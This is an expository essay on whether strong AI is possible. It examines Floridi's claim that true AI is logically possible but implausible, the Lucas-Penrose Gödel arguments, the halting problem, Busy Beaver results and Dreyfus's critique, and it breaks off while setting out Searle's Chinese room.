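# Strong AI as logically possible but practically implausible, and the importance of machines that do not understand

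## What the claim says and what its terms mean

The philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), an essay for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". By "true AI" he meant a machine with a real mind, like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and unlike a phone's voice assistant. If he is right, people who fear a takeover by such a machine fear something that will almost certainly never exist. They would do better to watch existing machines, which in his view understand nothing and outperform people at more tasks every year. But people who take his advice will be badly prepared if he is wrong, or if a machine can be dangerous without a mind.

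Much of the disagreement over this claim comes from its terms. People can mean quite different things by "possible", "AI" and "understanding".

### Four senses of "possible"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what cannot be the case or what one cannot do, which all seem true but for different reasons. Nobody can be a married bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of the laws of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. A discussion of AI also needs a sense of "possible" that depends on whether anyone is at all likely to do the thing. Engineers could start building a full-size copy of the Great Pyramid tomorrow, but almost certainly nobody will pay for one.

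The senses of "possible" differ in how much of the world one holds fixed. If one fixes only logic and the meanings of words, nearly everything is possible, including faster-than-light travel. Adding the laws of nature rules out faster-than-light travel, and adding the money, materials, time and know-how that people actually have rules out the one-hour flight too. Likelihood comes in degrees, but it also depends on further facts, mostly about what people want and what they will pay for. So something that contradicts itself is ruled out in every sense, while something that merely avoids contradiction has met only the weakest requirement. No amount of engineering will produce a married bachelor, but practical limits can change, and a flight that is out of reach today may be routine in a century.

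By the standard definition, given in another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. Floridi uses the phrase a bit more loosely, for anything one can suppose without contradiction, and he thinks very little follows from it. He points out that you can suppose without contradiction that a relative you have never heard of has just died and left you ten million dollars. He also hedges, writing that a superintelligence involves no contradiction "to the best of our current and foreseeable knowledge".

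The hedge is justified because some impossibilities do not show up as contradictions. The usual example comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Gold has atomic number 79, and on Kripke's account nothing with a different atomic number could be gold, however yellow and heavy it was. Yet chemists had to discover gold's atomic number, because nobody could have worked it out by thinking about the word "gold". If having a mind depended on living tissue in the way that being gold depends on having 79 protons, a digital mind would be impossible, but nobody could discover this by looking for a contradiction. Saying that strong AI is free of contradiction therefore leaves open whether a digital mind is possible.

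Floridi has since said that true AI is possible in the way that a calculation lasting longer than the universe is possible. Such a calculation is logically possible, since each step is ordinary arithmetic and nothing in its description is contradictory, but nobody will ever finish it because there isn't enough time. He puts true AI in the same position because people lack the knowledge to build it. He says nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it, partly because people understand so little about how their own brains work. People can sometimes overcome a lack of knowledge, unlike the calculation's lack of time.

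Many supporters of AI also accept that strong AI is logically possible. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) argues the optimistic side of a planned debate book, but he claims only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think that AI won't succeed. He allows that it may still fail for lack of time, funding or human ingenuity. He also cites the cognitive science pioneer Margaret Boden, who saw no obstacle in principle to human-level AI and thought the real question was whether it is likely in practice. These writers therefore disagree with Floridi mostly about whether strong AI is implausible.

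### Strong AI and human-level AI

In 1980, the American philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to name the thesis that running the right program is enough to have a mind, with understanding in the full sense of the word. People now also use the term for a machine that would have a mind in this way. "Human-level AI" describes a system that performs as well as people across most intellectual tasks, whether or not it has a mind. Floridi's "true AI" covers both strong AI and artificial general intelligence, so readers have to work out each time whether he means having a mind or performing well.

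A phone can now beat a chess master, though for a long time it seemed obvious that a machine would have to think to do so. Goethe, as Rapaport recalls, called the game a touchstone of human intelligence. The program examines possible moves and the replies to them, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move with the best score. Few people would say that the phone wants to win, or that it knows there is somebody on the other side of the board. Floridi concludes that being better at accomplishing a task is not the same as being better at thinking, and he compares the difference to that between a person and a dishwasher. He repeats the comparison ten years later in an interview (Floridi, Schismenos and Perperidis, 2025), adding that a guest who finds clean dishes in the kitchen cannot tell from the dishes who or what washed them.

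A chess program performs well at a single task without having a mind. Human-level AI would perform well at nearly every mental task that people do, and writers disagree about whether it could do so without a mind. Strong AI, in turn, does not require human-level ability. A program with a mind about as rich as a mouse's would prove Searle's opponents right about strong AI, even though it could not do algebra.

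Floridi's sentence can be read as a forecast about human-level AI or as a claim about strong AI, and different evidence bears on each reading. The forecast is that machines will not reach a certain standard of performance, so a machine that reached it would prove the forecast wrong. The claim about strong AI could still be true however well machines perform. Someone who already believes that the right sort of performance is enough for a mind would count that success as evidence of one, but someone who believes that a mind requires something more would not.

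### Three meanings of "understanding"

Many people use "understanding" to mean a conscious grasp of what words or situations mean. Someone who doesn't know the Georgian script can look at a page of Georgian and grasp nothing, but when they read a translation, it makes sense to them and they are aware that it does. Searle appealed to this sense of understanding in his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in a language he does not know by following written rules.

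Others care about a system's inner organisation and are willing to leave consciousness aside. They require, roughly, that the system have a connected model of its subject, so that what it knows about rain affects what it says about umbrellas. Rapaport takes a similar view when he says that a generally intelligent program would need a single network of meanings connecting everything it understands. A program that looked up each correct answer in a list, however long, would not qualify.

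Understanding can also mean reliable use. On this view, understanding a word consists only in using it correctly in enough different circumstances. The British philosopher Michael Dummett wrote in 1976 that one could credit a Martian or a robot with knowing what a language means, as justifiably as a human speaker, provided that it behaved in the ways essential to speaking the language. Its internal mechanism could be entirely different.

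One of Floridi's examples can be used to compare all three meanings of "understand", although he uses it to make a different point. In the 2025 interview, Floridi and colleagues discuss an AI system assembling a million-piece jigsaw behind a transparent screen. A person watching from the other side sees Raphael's *School of Athens* take shape, and finds it almost irresistible to think that whoever is doing this can tell sky from stonework. But the pieces are all white on the system's side, and it fits them together by shape alone. Floridi concludes that it understands nothing. Someone who judges understanding by reliable use might reply that the system plainly understands how to do jigsaws, since every piece ends up in the right place. Someone who judges it by inner organisation would say that the system has a fine model of the shapes but no model of the picture. All three could agree on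 every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether it understands, because they mean different things by "understand". The question has no answer until someone specifies which meaning they are using.

The same trouble arises with people. Rapaport quotes a newspaper report on patients who had stopped responding to anything. Researchers gave them instructions through headphones while recording the electrical activity of their brains, and the brains of about 15 per cent of these unresponsive patients reacted to the commands. Jan Claassen, one of the researchers, said that the team did not know whether these patients really understood. The patients used no language by which to judge. Some of the organisation was evidently still working, but the recordings could not show whether there was any conscious grasp.

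Floridi's own meaning does not fit any of the three exactly. When he denies that computers handle meaning, he is referring to the way humans make sense of the world, seeing a place *as* a jungle rather than a forest or a garden, and to their ability to think about other places and times. This is closer to conscious grasp than to reliable use, though he describes it as interpreting and says little about what it feels like. When a writer says that machines "do not understand", it helps to check which of these things they are said to lack, because a system could lack conscious grasp and still have the other two.

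### What computers can do in principle

In these debates, "computer" usually means something more abstract than a physical machine. In 1936, while working on the foundations of mathematics, the British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to show that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the formal logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), whether it can be derived in that logic. To do this he needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure, which he gave by describing an imaginary machine.

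A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, and each square is either blank or holds one symbol. The machine looks at one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of internal states, and it follows a fixed list of rules. Each rule has five parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* sets them out: the present state, the symbol on the square, the symbol to put there instead, the direction in which to move, and the state to go into next. Here is a complete machine that starts on a blank tape:

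- In state 1, on a blank square: leave it blank, move right, go into state 2.
- In state 2, on a blank square: write 1, move right, go into state 1.

It will produce blank, 1, blank, 1 and so on forever. A machine with a few more states and rules can add two numbers.

Each of these machines does one job, because its rules are built in. Turing also showed that a single machine, called the universal machine, can do the job of any other. Its rules are fixed too, but they have it read a description of another machine from the tape, look up the rule that machine would apply next, carry it out, and repeat. Changing the description on the tape changes what the universal machine does. Rapaport points out that a laptop or a phone is a physical version of the universal machine, and that installing an app amounts to writing a new description on the tape.

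Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step method can compute. (Alonzo Church was an American logician who reached an equivalent result independently.) This includes what the artificial neural networks behind recent AI compute, since one could write their algorithms as rules for a Turing machine, though doing so would be impractical. The thesis concerns what a machine can compute, not how it does so. Two machines may give identical answers but work in different ways, which matters to anyone who thinks that understanding depends on inner organisation.

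### Uncomputable and intractable problems

Turing gave his machine unlimited tape and time, so that no problem would count as beyond it merely because it ran out of either. If even this machine cannot solve a problem, then no computer that anybody could ever build will solve it, and the problem is uncomputable. One example is the question about first-order logic that Turing started from. Another is the problem of telling, for any program whatever, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. No single program can answer this correctly for all programs, although, as Rapaport stresses, there may well be a program that gives the right answer about a particular one.

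In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004), a problem is computable if a computing device can solve it in principle, even though the device might need more memory than could be made from all the atoms in the universe. Computer scientists therefore also separate problems that an efficient method can solve in practice from intractable ones, which may be solvable in principle but have no such method, as described in the encyclopedia's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

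Whether a method is practical depends on how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. A method that needs *n*² steps for a problem of size *n* takes 10,000 steps at size 100, which is trivial for a computer. A method that has to try every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices needs 2ⁿ steps. At size 100 that is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take some forty thousand years on a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second. At size 150 the same computer would need roughly three billion times the present age of the universe. By the usual convention, a method counts as efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

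*Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, uses jigsaw puzzles to illustrate a kind of problem whose answers are much easier to check than to find. If the pieces carry no helpful pattern, finding the right arrangement may require a long search that becomes unfeasible for a large puzzle, but anyone can see at a glance whether a finished puzzle is correct.

These two kinds of limit fall under different senses of "possible". To suppose that some Turing machine solves an uncomputable problem is to suppose a contradiction. An intractable problem involves no contradiction and fails for lack of time or memory, like Floridi's endless calculation. Rapaport's example is perfect chess. A diagram of every possible game of noughts and crosses fits on one sheet of paper, and in principle one could draw the same diagram for chess and read off the best move in every position.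 But it would take more space and time than the universe contains. (Strictly speaking "intractable" describes how a problem grows, and a chessboard has a fixed size, so this is a looser use of the word.)

A phone can still play superb chess. It uses heuristics, which Rapaport defines as algorithms for a different but related problem whose solution is good enough for the original one. Route-planning software does the same for the problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Rapaport writes that full human-level cognition is probably at least as complex as chess, so even if all of it turns out to be computable, the best engineers can hope for may be a robot with nearly perfect intelligence.

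## What Turing machines cannot compute, and arguments from that to minds, 1936 to 1995

The halting problem is to tell, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. No computer could solve it in a universe of any size, whereas perfect chess is out of reach only because our universe is too small and will not last long enough. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to use this result, or a closely related theorem, to show that no computer could match a human mind. If they were right, true AI is logically impossible, contrary to Floridi's claim.

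### The halting proof

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one that starts at zero and keeps adding 1 until it reaches a negative number runs forever, given enough memory. For some short programs, nobody knows which they will do. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. A short program can check these even numbers in order and stop at the first exception. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture, so nobody knows whether this program stops.

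A general method for answering such questions would therefore be valuable. The proof that no program can provide one starts by assuming that such a program exists.

1. Suppose there is a program, Checker, that takes the text of any program together with the input for that program. After a finite time Checker prints either "stops" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
2. Use Checker to build a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and runs Checker to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If Checker prints "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.
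3. Now give Contrary its own text. Contrary runs Checker to find out what Contrary will do with this very input.
4. If Checker prints "stops", Contrary loops forever, so Checker was wrong. If Checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops, so Checker was wrong again.
5. But Checker is supposed to be always right. So there is no such program.

A program can take its own text as input. For example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own code. Anyone who had Checker could also write Contrary in a few minutes by adding the extra instructions, so the contradiction must come from assuming that Checker exists. Many writers credit this theorem to Turing, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects a number of their statements. But his 1936 paper asked slightly different questions, about what a machine will go on printing, and the name "halting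 problem" came later.

Real programs can do part of Checker's job if they are allowed to give no answer in some cases. Suppose a program called Cautious never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever without giving one. We can build a new Contrary from Cautious in the same way as before. Any answer Cautious printed about this Contrary would be wrong, so it never prints one, and Contrary waits for it forever. Anyone who has followed the reasoning and is sure that Cautious never makes a mistake now knows that this Contrary runs forever, which Cautious will never report. People therefore seem able to work out something that the program cannot, and Lucas and Penrose both built on this impression.

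### The five-state Busy Beaver

The halting proof rules out a single program that is right about all programs, but not one that is right about a given finite collection of them. Ten programs can be labelled "stops" or "runs forever" in 1,024 ways. Exactly one of these labellings is correct, and a trivial program will print it. Finding out which one is correct may be very hard, but the halting proof does not show that anyone who tries must fail.

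The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver game in 1962 as a very simple example of something no program can compute. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols takes before stopping, when started on a blank tape. A two-state machine that writes blank, 1, blank, 1 and so on forever does not count, because it never stops. The longest-running two-state machine that stops takes six steps.

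No program can find S(*n*) for every *n*, because such a program would solve the halting problem. To learn whether a five-state machine ever stops, one would compute S(5) and run the machine for that many steps. If it were still running after that, it would never stop.

Some individual values have been proved. In 1963 Radó called the situation for four states "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof in 1983 that S(4) is 107, and predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five states. By then Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could show that no other machine that stops ran longer. An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, released a proof that none did in the spring of 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues,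 2025) describes how the proof works. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but the collaborators' enumeration left only 181,385,789 to examine. They wrote a series of programs rather like Cautious, each of which could settle large families of machines and gave no answer for the rest. Thirteen machines were left over, and each needed its own proof that it never stops. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 10⁵¹ steps. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, verified the result.

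The collaborators knew that they could not have a universal method for deciding whether a machine halts. They suspect that some of the six-state machines are beyond present mathematics. But the halting theorem never ruled out settling every five-state machine, and it does not help show that a machine cannot do some limited list of things that people do.

### Turing's reply to the mathematical objection

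Turing considered whether such theorems count against thinking machines. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing accepted that any digital computer playing this game must fail on some yes-or-no questions, even with unlimited memory and time. The interrogator could describe a machine related in a certain simple way to the one being questioned, and ask whether the machine described will ever answer "Yes" to any question. The machine being questioned will answer wrongly or not at all. The mathematical objection, as Turing called it, is that the human intellect does not have this limitation.

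Turing's short answer was that people had stated this last part "without any sort of proof". He did not think this settled the matter, because someone who sees a machine fail on its critical question feels superior, and he thought the feeling genuine. But he added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, since another may answer the question correctly. He wrote that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, and then other machines cleverer again.

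He was right about the burden of proof. Showing that machines have a limit does not show that people lack it, so anyone who wanted to revive the objection had to point to something that people can do and a given machine cannot.

### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

Lucas thought he had found it in a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms, with rules for deriving further statements, and the rules are precise enough for a machine to check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that it cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers.

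Gödel gave every formula and every proof in a formal system F a number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He could then construct a sentence of arithmetic, the Gödel sentence G(F), that amounts to "There is no proof of this sentence in F." Suppose F did prove G(F). F can do enough arithmetic to confirm that this proof exists, so it would also prove the negation of G(F) and contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

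Gregory Chaitin remarks in *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* that the computer was already implicit in Gödel's paper, though ordinary readers at the time could not have seen it. A version of Gödel's result also follows from the halting proof. Suppose a formal system proved only truths and could prove, for every program, either that the program stops or that it doesn't. Then one could build Checker by searching through the system's proofs one by one until the answer turned up. Checker cannot exist, so no such system can exist.

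Gödel's second theorem followed quickly from the first: a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. This also limits which Busy Beaver values can be proved within such a system. Most modern mathematics can be carried out within ZF, a system of axioms for set theory. Blanchard and colleagues report a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF and stops only if it finds one. Proving the value of S(748) would settle whether this machine stops, and hence whether ZF is consistent. So if ZF is consistent, nobody can prove the value of S(748) within it.

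Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and of starting assumptions. One can write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, and the statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
2. If the system is consistent and capable of simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
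3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the person's mind is not that machine.
5. The same applies to any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An obvious response is to add the machine's Gödel sentence as an axiom, but this creates a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas shows that the response fails even if the machine has a procedure for adding Gödel sentences without end, because that machine also has a Gödel sentence. He presents the dispute as a game in which the mechanist, who thinks minds are machines, must propose a definite machine, and Lucas then finds a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove.

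This deals with part of Turing's reply, because Lucas does not need one mind that beats all machines at once. If every machine differs from a mind in at least one respect, however trivial, then no machine is a mind. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) looked back on his paper and conceded that Turing's theorem would have been easier to prove and applies to machines directly, but said that Gödel's theorem gave him something more.

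The philosopher C. Whiteley answered in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) that a "logical conjuring-trick" could not settle such an issue. He gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it seems to be true, and everyone else can say so without difficulty. Yet nobody would conclude that other people have a kind of mind Lucas lacks. The example suggests that being unable to assert a sentence about oneself may not be a serious defect, but it does not identify the faulty step in Lucas's argument.

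### What people know about their own consistency

The problem is in the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F can prove this conditional itself. A person gets further than F only by also knowing that F is consistent. People may have good reason to believe that a simple system is consistent. But if a person is a machine and F is the system by which their own mind works, then by Gödel's second theorem they cannot prove F's consistency by their own means, and they are in the same position as F. A mechanist can therefore deny the third step in the only case that matters to the argument.

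The American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in conversation with Lucas before Lucas's paper appeared, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. Putnam also suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem would not apply. Lucas reasonably replied that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything. People withdraw one of two contradictory claims when they notice the conflict, which makes them fallible rather than systematically inconsistent.

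Lucas was less convincing on how people know that they are consistent. He argued that they may have informal grounds for thinking so, and that they must assume it if thought is to be possible at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that having to assume something does not make it true. Lucas himself recalls that naive set theory was deeply embedded in common sense and still turned out to contain a contradiction. Gödel's theorem also allows a machine to be confident of its consistency on informal grounds, so long as it does not count this as a proof.

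The American philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised another difficulty in 1967. To construct a machine's Gödel sentence, a person must know the machine's program and understand it well. If the human mind runs on a program, that program is probably too complicated for anyone to do this. Benacerraf thought the most that follows is that either no formal system captures everything people can do in arithmetic, or people cannot understand any system that does.

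Lucas replied in *Satan stultified* (1968) that he had never offered a direct proof, only a way of refuting any particular version of mechanism that somebody put forward. He also accepted Benacerraf's point that the argument needed philosophical premises as well as mathematics. But this means his argument achieves much less, because it cannot refute a mechanist who does not specify a machine. Someone can reasonably believe that the brain works like *some* program without being able to write the program down, just as one can believe that the weather obeys the laws of physics without knowing where every molecule of air is.

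Gödel had been more careful in a 1951 lecture, where he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or certain mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. He seems to have favoured the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it.

### Penrose's versions

Roger Penrose, a British mathematical physicist, took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), where he relied on Turing's theorem. His version concerns soundness, which here means never giving a wrong answer, and one can set it out like this:

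1. Suppose that mathematicians find out which programs never stop by following some algorithm A, and that they know A to be sound.
2. From A one can construct a program that never stops, although A can never establish this. (The Contrary that waits forever for Cautious is such a program.)
3. Mathematicians who know that A is sound can follow this reasoning, so they know that the program never stops.
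4. So they know something that A cannot establish, and A is not the algorithm they follow.

In answering his critics, Penrose (1996) said his conclusion was that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to ascertain mathematical truth. He noted that none of his nine commentators had disputed it. They had little reason to, because the claim is compatible with mathematicians following a sound algorithm that they cannot know is sound. Chalmers considers this the natural view for a supporter of AI.

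Penrose tried to rule this out in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued, among other things, that any such algorithm reduces to axioms and rules. Mathematicians would see that each axiom was true and each rule valid, since they would hardly rely on rules they found dubious, and so they would know that the whole was sound. Chalmers replies that the algorithm might simulate an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually gives a verdict. One can always translate such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be about as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid. He adds that AI researchers were already using artificial neural networks that do not break down into axioms and rules of inference.

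Penrose thought an algorithm of this sort was very far-fetched, though he did not claim it was impossible. It would have to cope with mathematics beyond the reach of ZF, an ability that did not help our remote ancestors, so he could not see how natural selection would have produced it. He granted that his opponents' explanations were "logical possibilities" but asked whether they were "really plausible explanations". Floridi would later say something similar about true AI, whereas what Penrose found implausible was that human mathematicians are computers. This argument may be reasonable, but it is no longer a proof. A supporter of AI can answer that natural selection favoured a general ability to reason, which people much later applied to mathematics. Penrose himself thinks that selection favoured a general quality of understanding, and differs only in holding that no computer could have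 it.

The other argument of 1994 does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm. In the form that Chalmers gives it, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures my powers of reasoning, or for short that "I am F".
2. I know that I am sound, so on this supposition F is sound. So is the larger system F′, which consists of F plus the statement "I am F".
3. So I know that G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true.
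4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But if I am F and I am reasoning on the assumption that I am F, then my powers are those of F′.
6. So I both can and cannot establish G(F′), which is a contradiction, and I am not F. The same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers considered this much more challenging than the earlier arguments. He traced the fault to the words "I know that I am sound", using an argument he credits to discussions with Daryl McCullough. The argument concerns a person who can do arithmetic, draws simple inferences, and is aware of their own beliefs. Gödel's method gives a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G." The person can reason that if they believed G, they would believe both that they believed it and that they didn't. So if their beliefs are consistent, they do not believe G, and G is true. If they are also certain that their beliefs are consistent,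 they will conclude that G is true. But then they believe G, so their beliefs are inconsistent.

A person who is absolutely certain of their own consistency runs into a contradiction whether or not they are a computer, so Penrose was not justified in blaming the contradiction on the assumption that people are formal systems. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

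Penrose replied that the certainty need only cover statements that some specified program never stops. Chalmers's sentence G is not such a statement, so it is no longer a problem. One can therefore consistently trust oneself within a limited field. It is less clear whether Penrose's own argument still works under this restriction, because it depends on the thought "if I am F, then G(F′) is true", which is not a statement that some program never stops either. Premise 2 therefore remains in dispute, whereas Lucas's third step lacks support.

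Other critics doubted that mathematicians are sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that nobody refuted Alfred Kempe's flawed 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem until 1890. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that he meant what they can perceive in principle. But for eleven years competent mathematicians could not tell this mistake from an established truth, and mathematicians today cannot easily tell which of their own certainties are safe.

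### What the argument would prove if it worked

If Lucas were right, a program with all the abilities of a human mathematician would have to remain consistent and yet produce its own Gödel sentence as true. That is a contradiction, so such a program would be logically impossible, however much money or knowledge of the brain its builders had. Floridi, who himself appeals to the limits of Turing machines, could then no longer call true AI logically possible. Lucas's argument has not succeeded, and because it concerns only logical possibility, it gives no reason to think strong AI unlikely either.

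Even a successful argument would rule out less than it seems to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such an argument would show strong AI to be false, but it uses the term for a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people. Strong AI in the sense that Searle defined and rejected could still be true, because a program could have a mouse's mind without being able to understand Gödel sentences. David Coder objected in 1969 that many people cannot understand Gödel's theorem, so Lucas had shown at most that a few competent logicians are not machines. Lucas replied that nobody else is a machine either, and that this is just more obvious for logicians. His reply assumes that all human minds are alike in the relevant way, which Gödel's theorem cannot establish.

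Lucas also expected machines to outdo people at many things. He thought engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, but never one to simulate every piece. In 1983 another critic, D. Boyer, observed that everything a person says or writes in their life is finite, so a program could reproduce it all. Lucas answered that the issue is what a living person can do, not what they will turn out to have done. This is a good answer to whether people are machines, but Boyer's observation is more relevant to whether machines could take over people's work, because no job includes an endless series of Gödel sentences.

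Lucas allowed that Turing might be right in suggesting that a sufficiently complex machine could begin to have ideas of its own, much as a nuclear pile behaves quite differently above a critical size. People could then create minds by building them as well as by having children. But Lucas would no longer have called the result a machine, because nobody could work out even the limits of what it could do from its parts and their starting state.

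## The Chinese room and the objection about speed, 1965 to 1987

Lucas meant his argument to cover every possible program, so he did not need to examine a real one. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) examined what researchers had built and found that program after program had done well at first and then stopped improving. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. American government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation over ten years, and a leading researcher now called the outlook grim.

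Dreyfus wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had recruited him to evaluate its AI programme. According to Brey (2001), Newell and Simon, who ran the programme, criticised the paper vigorously. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a book-length rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which opens by accusing him of reviving an "old game".

### How a program could know what is relevant

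Dreyfus thought that these failures had a common cause, which he illustrated with betting on horses. A program could consider each horse's age, jockey and past performance, and might do better than the average tipster. But occasionally some other fact decides the race, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent fight with the owner. A program that had to check every fact that might matter would never finish, but if the programmer leaves some out, the program will sometimes miss one that an intelligent person would have noticed. Chess avoids this problem because its rules fix everything that could be relevant. Dreyfus believed that people manage in open situations because they keep a great deal at the edge of their awareness without examining it, as when someone notices a clock only once it stops ticking.

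Dreyfus (1972) argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that a programmer could not solve this by telling the program what kind of situation it is in. A knife has different uses at dinner, in an operating theatre and in a fight, so a program must identify the setting before it can identify what the knife is for. But it can recognise the setting only from the objects and words in it, and which of those are significant depends on a wider setting, which it must also recognise. The programmer could end this regress only by writing down everything that people take for granted, and Dreyfus thought nobody could do that.

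He was not entirely consistent about whether this limit was one of practice or principle. He accepted that the brain is part of the physical world, so a digital computer with enough memory and time could simulate it. He added that this was no help in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. Yet he also wrote that reproducing everyday adult behaviour directly by digital methods was impossible in principle. The two statements are compatible if the second covers only programs that apply rules to facts about the everyday world, and not those that simulate the brain's physics. He also saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its parts were sufficiently like ours.

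Some of his stronger claims have not held up well. In 1965 he argued that a chess program could not keep refining its definition of "danger" without becoming circular, and that it would then face a limit in principle. Chess programs went on to beat the best human players, so any such limit did not stop them from winning. His argument about relevance is better, but *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in an early-2000s edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, objects that it applies only to programs that reason logically from a list of facts and rules. Programs that learn, or that reason with probabilities, may cope better with open situations.

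Dreyfus had partly anticipated this. In 1972 he considered whether a computer might start out like a child and learn to be intelligent, and said that the question "takes us beyond present psychological understanding and present computer techniques". He was doubtful, because he suspected that learning itself required a sense of what was relevant. But his argument is a much better reason to give up on handwritten rules than on machines that learn.

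### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

In their introduction to a collection of AI papers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus remarked that, by this definition, whoever first climbed a tree had made some progress toward reaching the Moon. Each branch would bring the climber measurably closer, but he could go no higher than the top of the tree, and nothing he had learned about climbing would help him build a rocket.

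The comparison concerns practice because reaching the Moon is logically possible. Dreyfus himself pointed out that unmanned probes had already hit it. He made the same point about alchemy. People eventually got gold from lead, but only after they abandoned the alchemists' methods and began to study the atomic nucleus. So the comparison suggests that AI researchers might be pursuing a possible goal with a method that will never reach it. If they changed their method, the comparison would have no bearing on their chances.

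The analogy also doesn't show that AI research is like climbing a tree. Someone on the lower slopes of a mountain is making real progress toward the summit, and their early record may look much like the tree climber's. Dreyfus therefore needed his evidence of stagnation and his argument about relevance to show which climber AI research resembled. Decades later, in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, he credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the mistake of predicting ultimate success from limited early success. In 1965 Dreyfus was also careful about the opposite mistake, treating a few bad years as proof that a method has reached its limit. He said that only experiment could determine how far faster machines and cleverer programs would get, though he thought the boundary might be near.

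### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) supposed that programmers would succeed in writing a program that answered questions as well as a person, and asked whether it would thereby understand them. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. The program gave the same answer because Schank's team had given it general information about restaurants. According to strong AI as Searle defined it, such a program literally understands the story, and also explains how people understand it.

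To test this, Searle imagined doing the program's work himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room. The people outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch. The rules pick out symbols by their shapes alone.
3. They give him a third batch, with further English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response.
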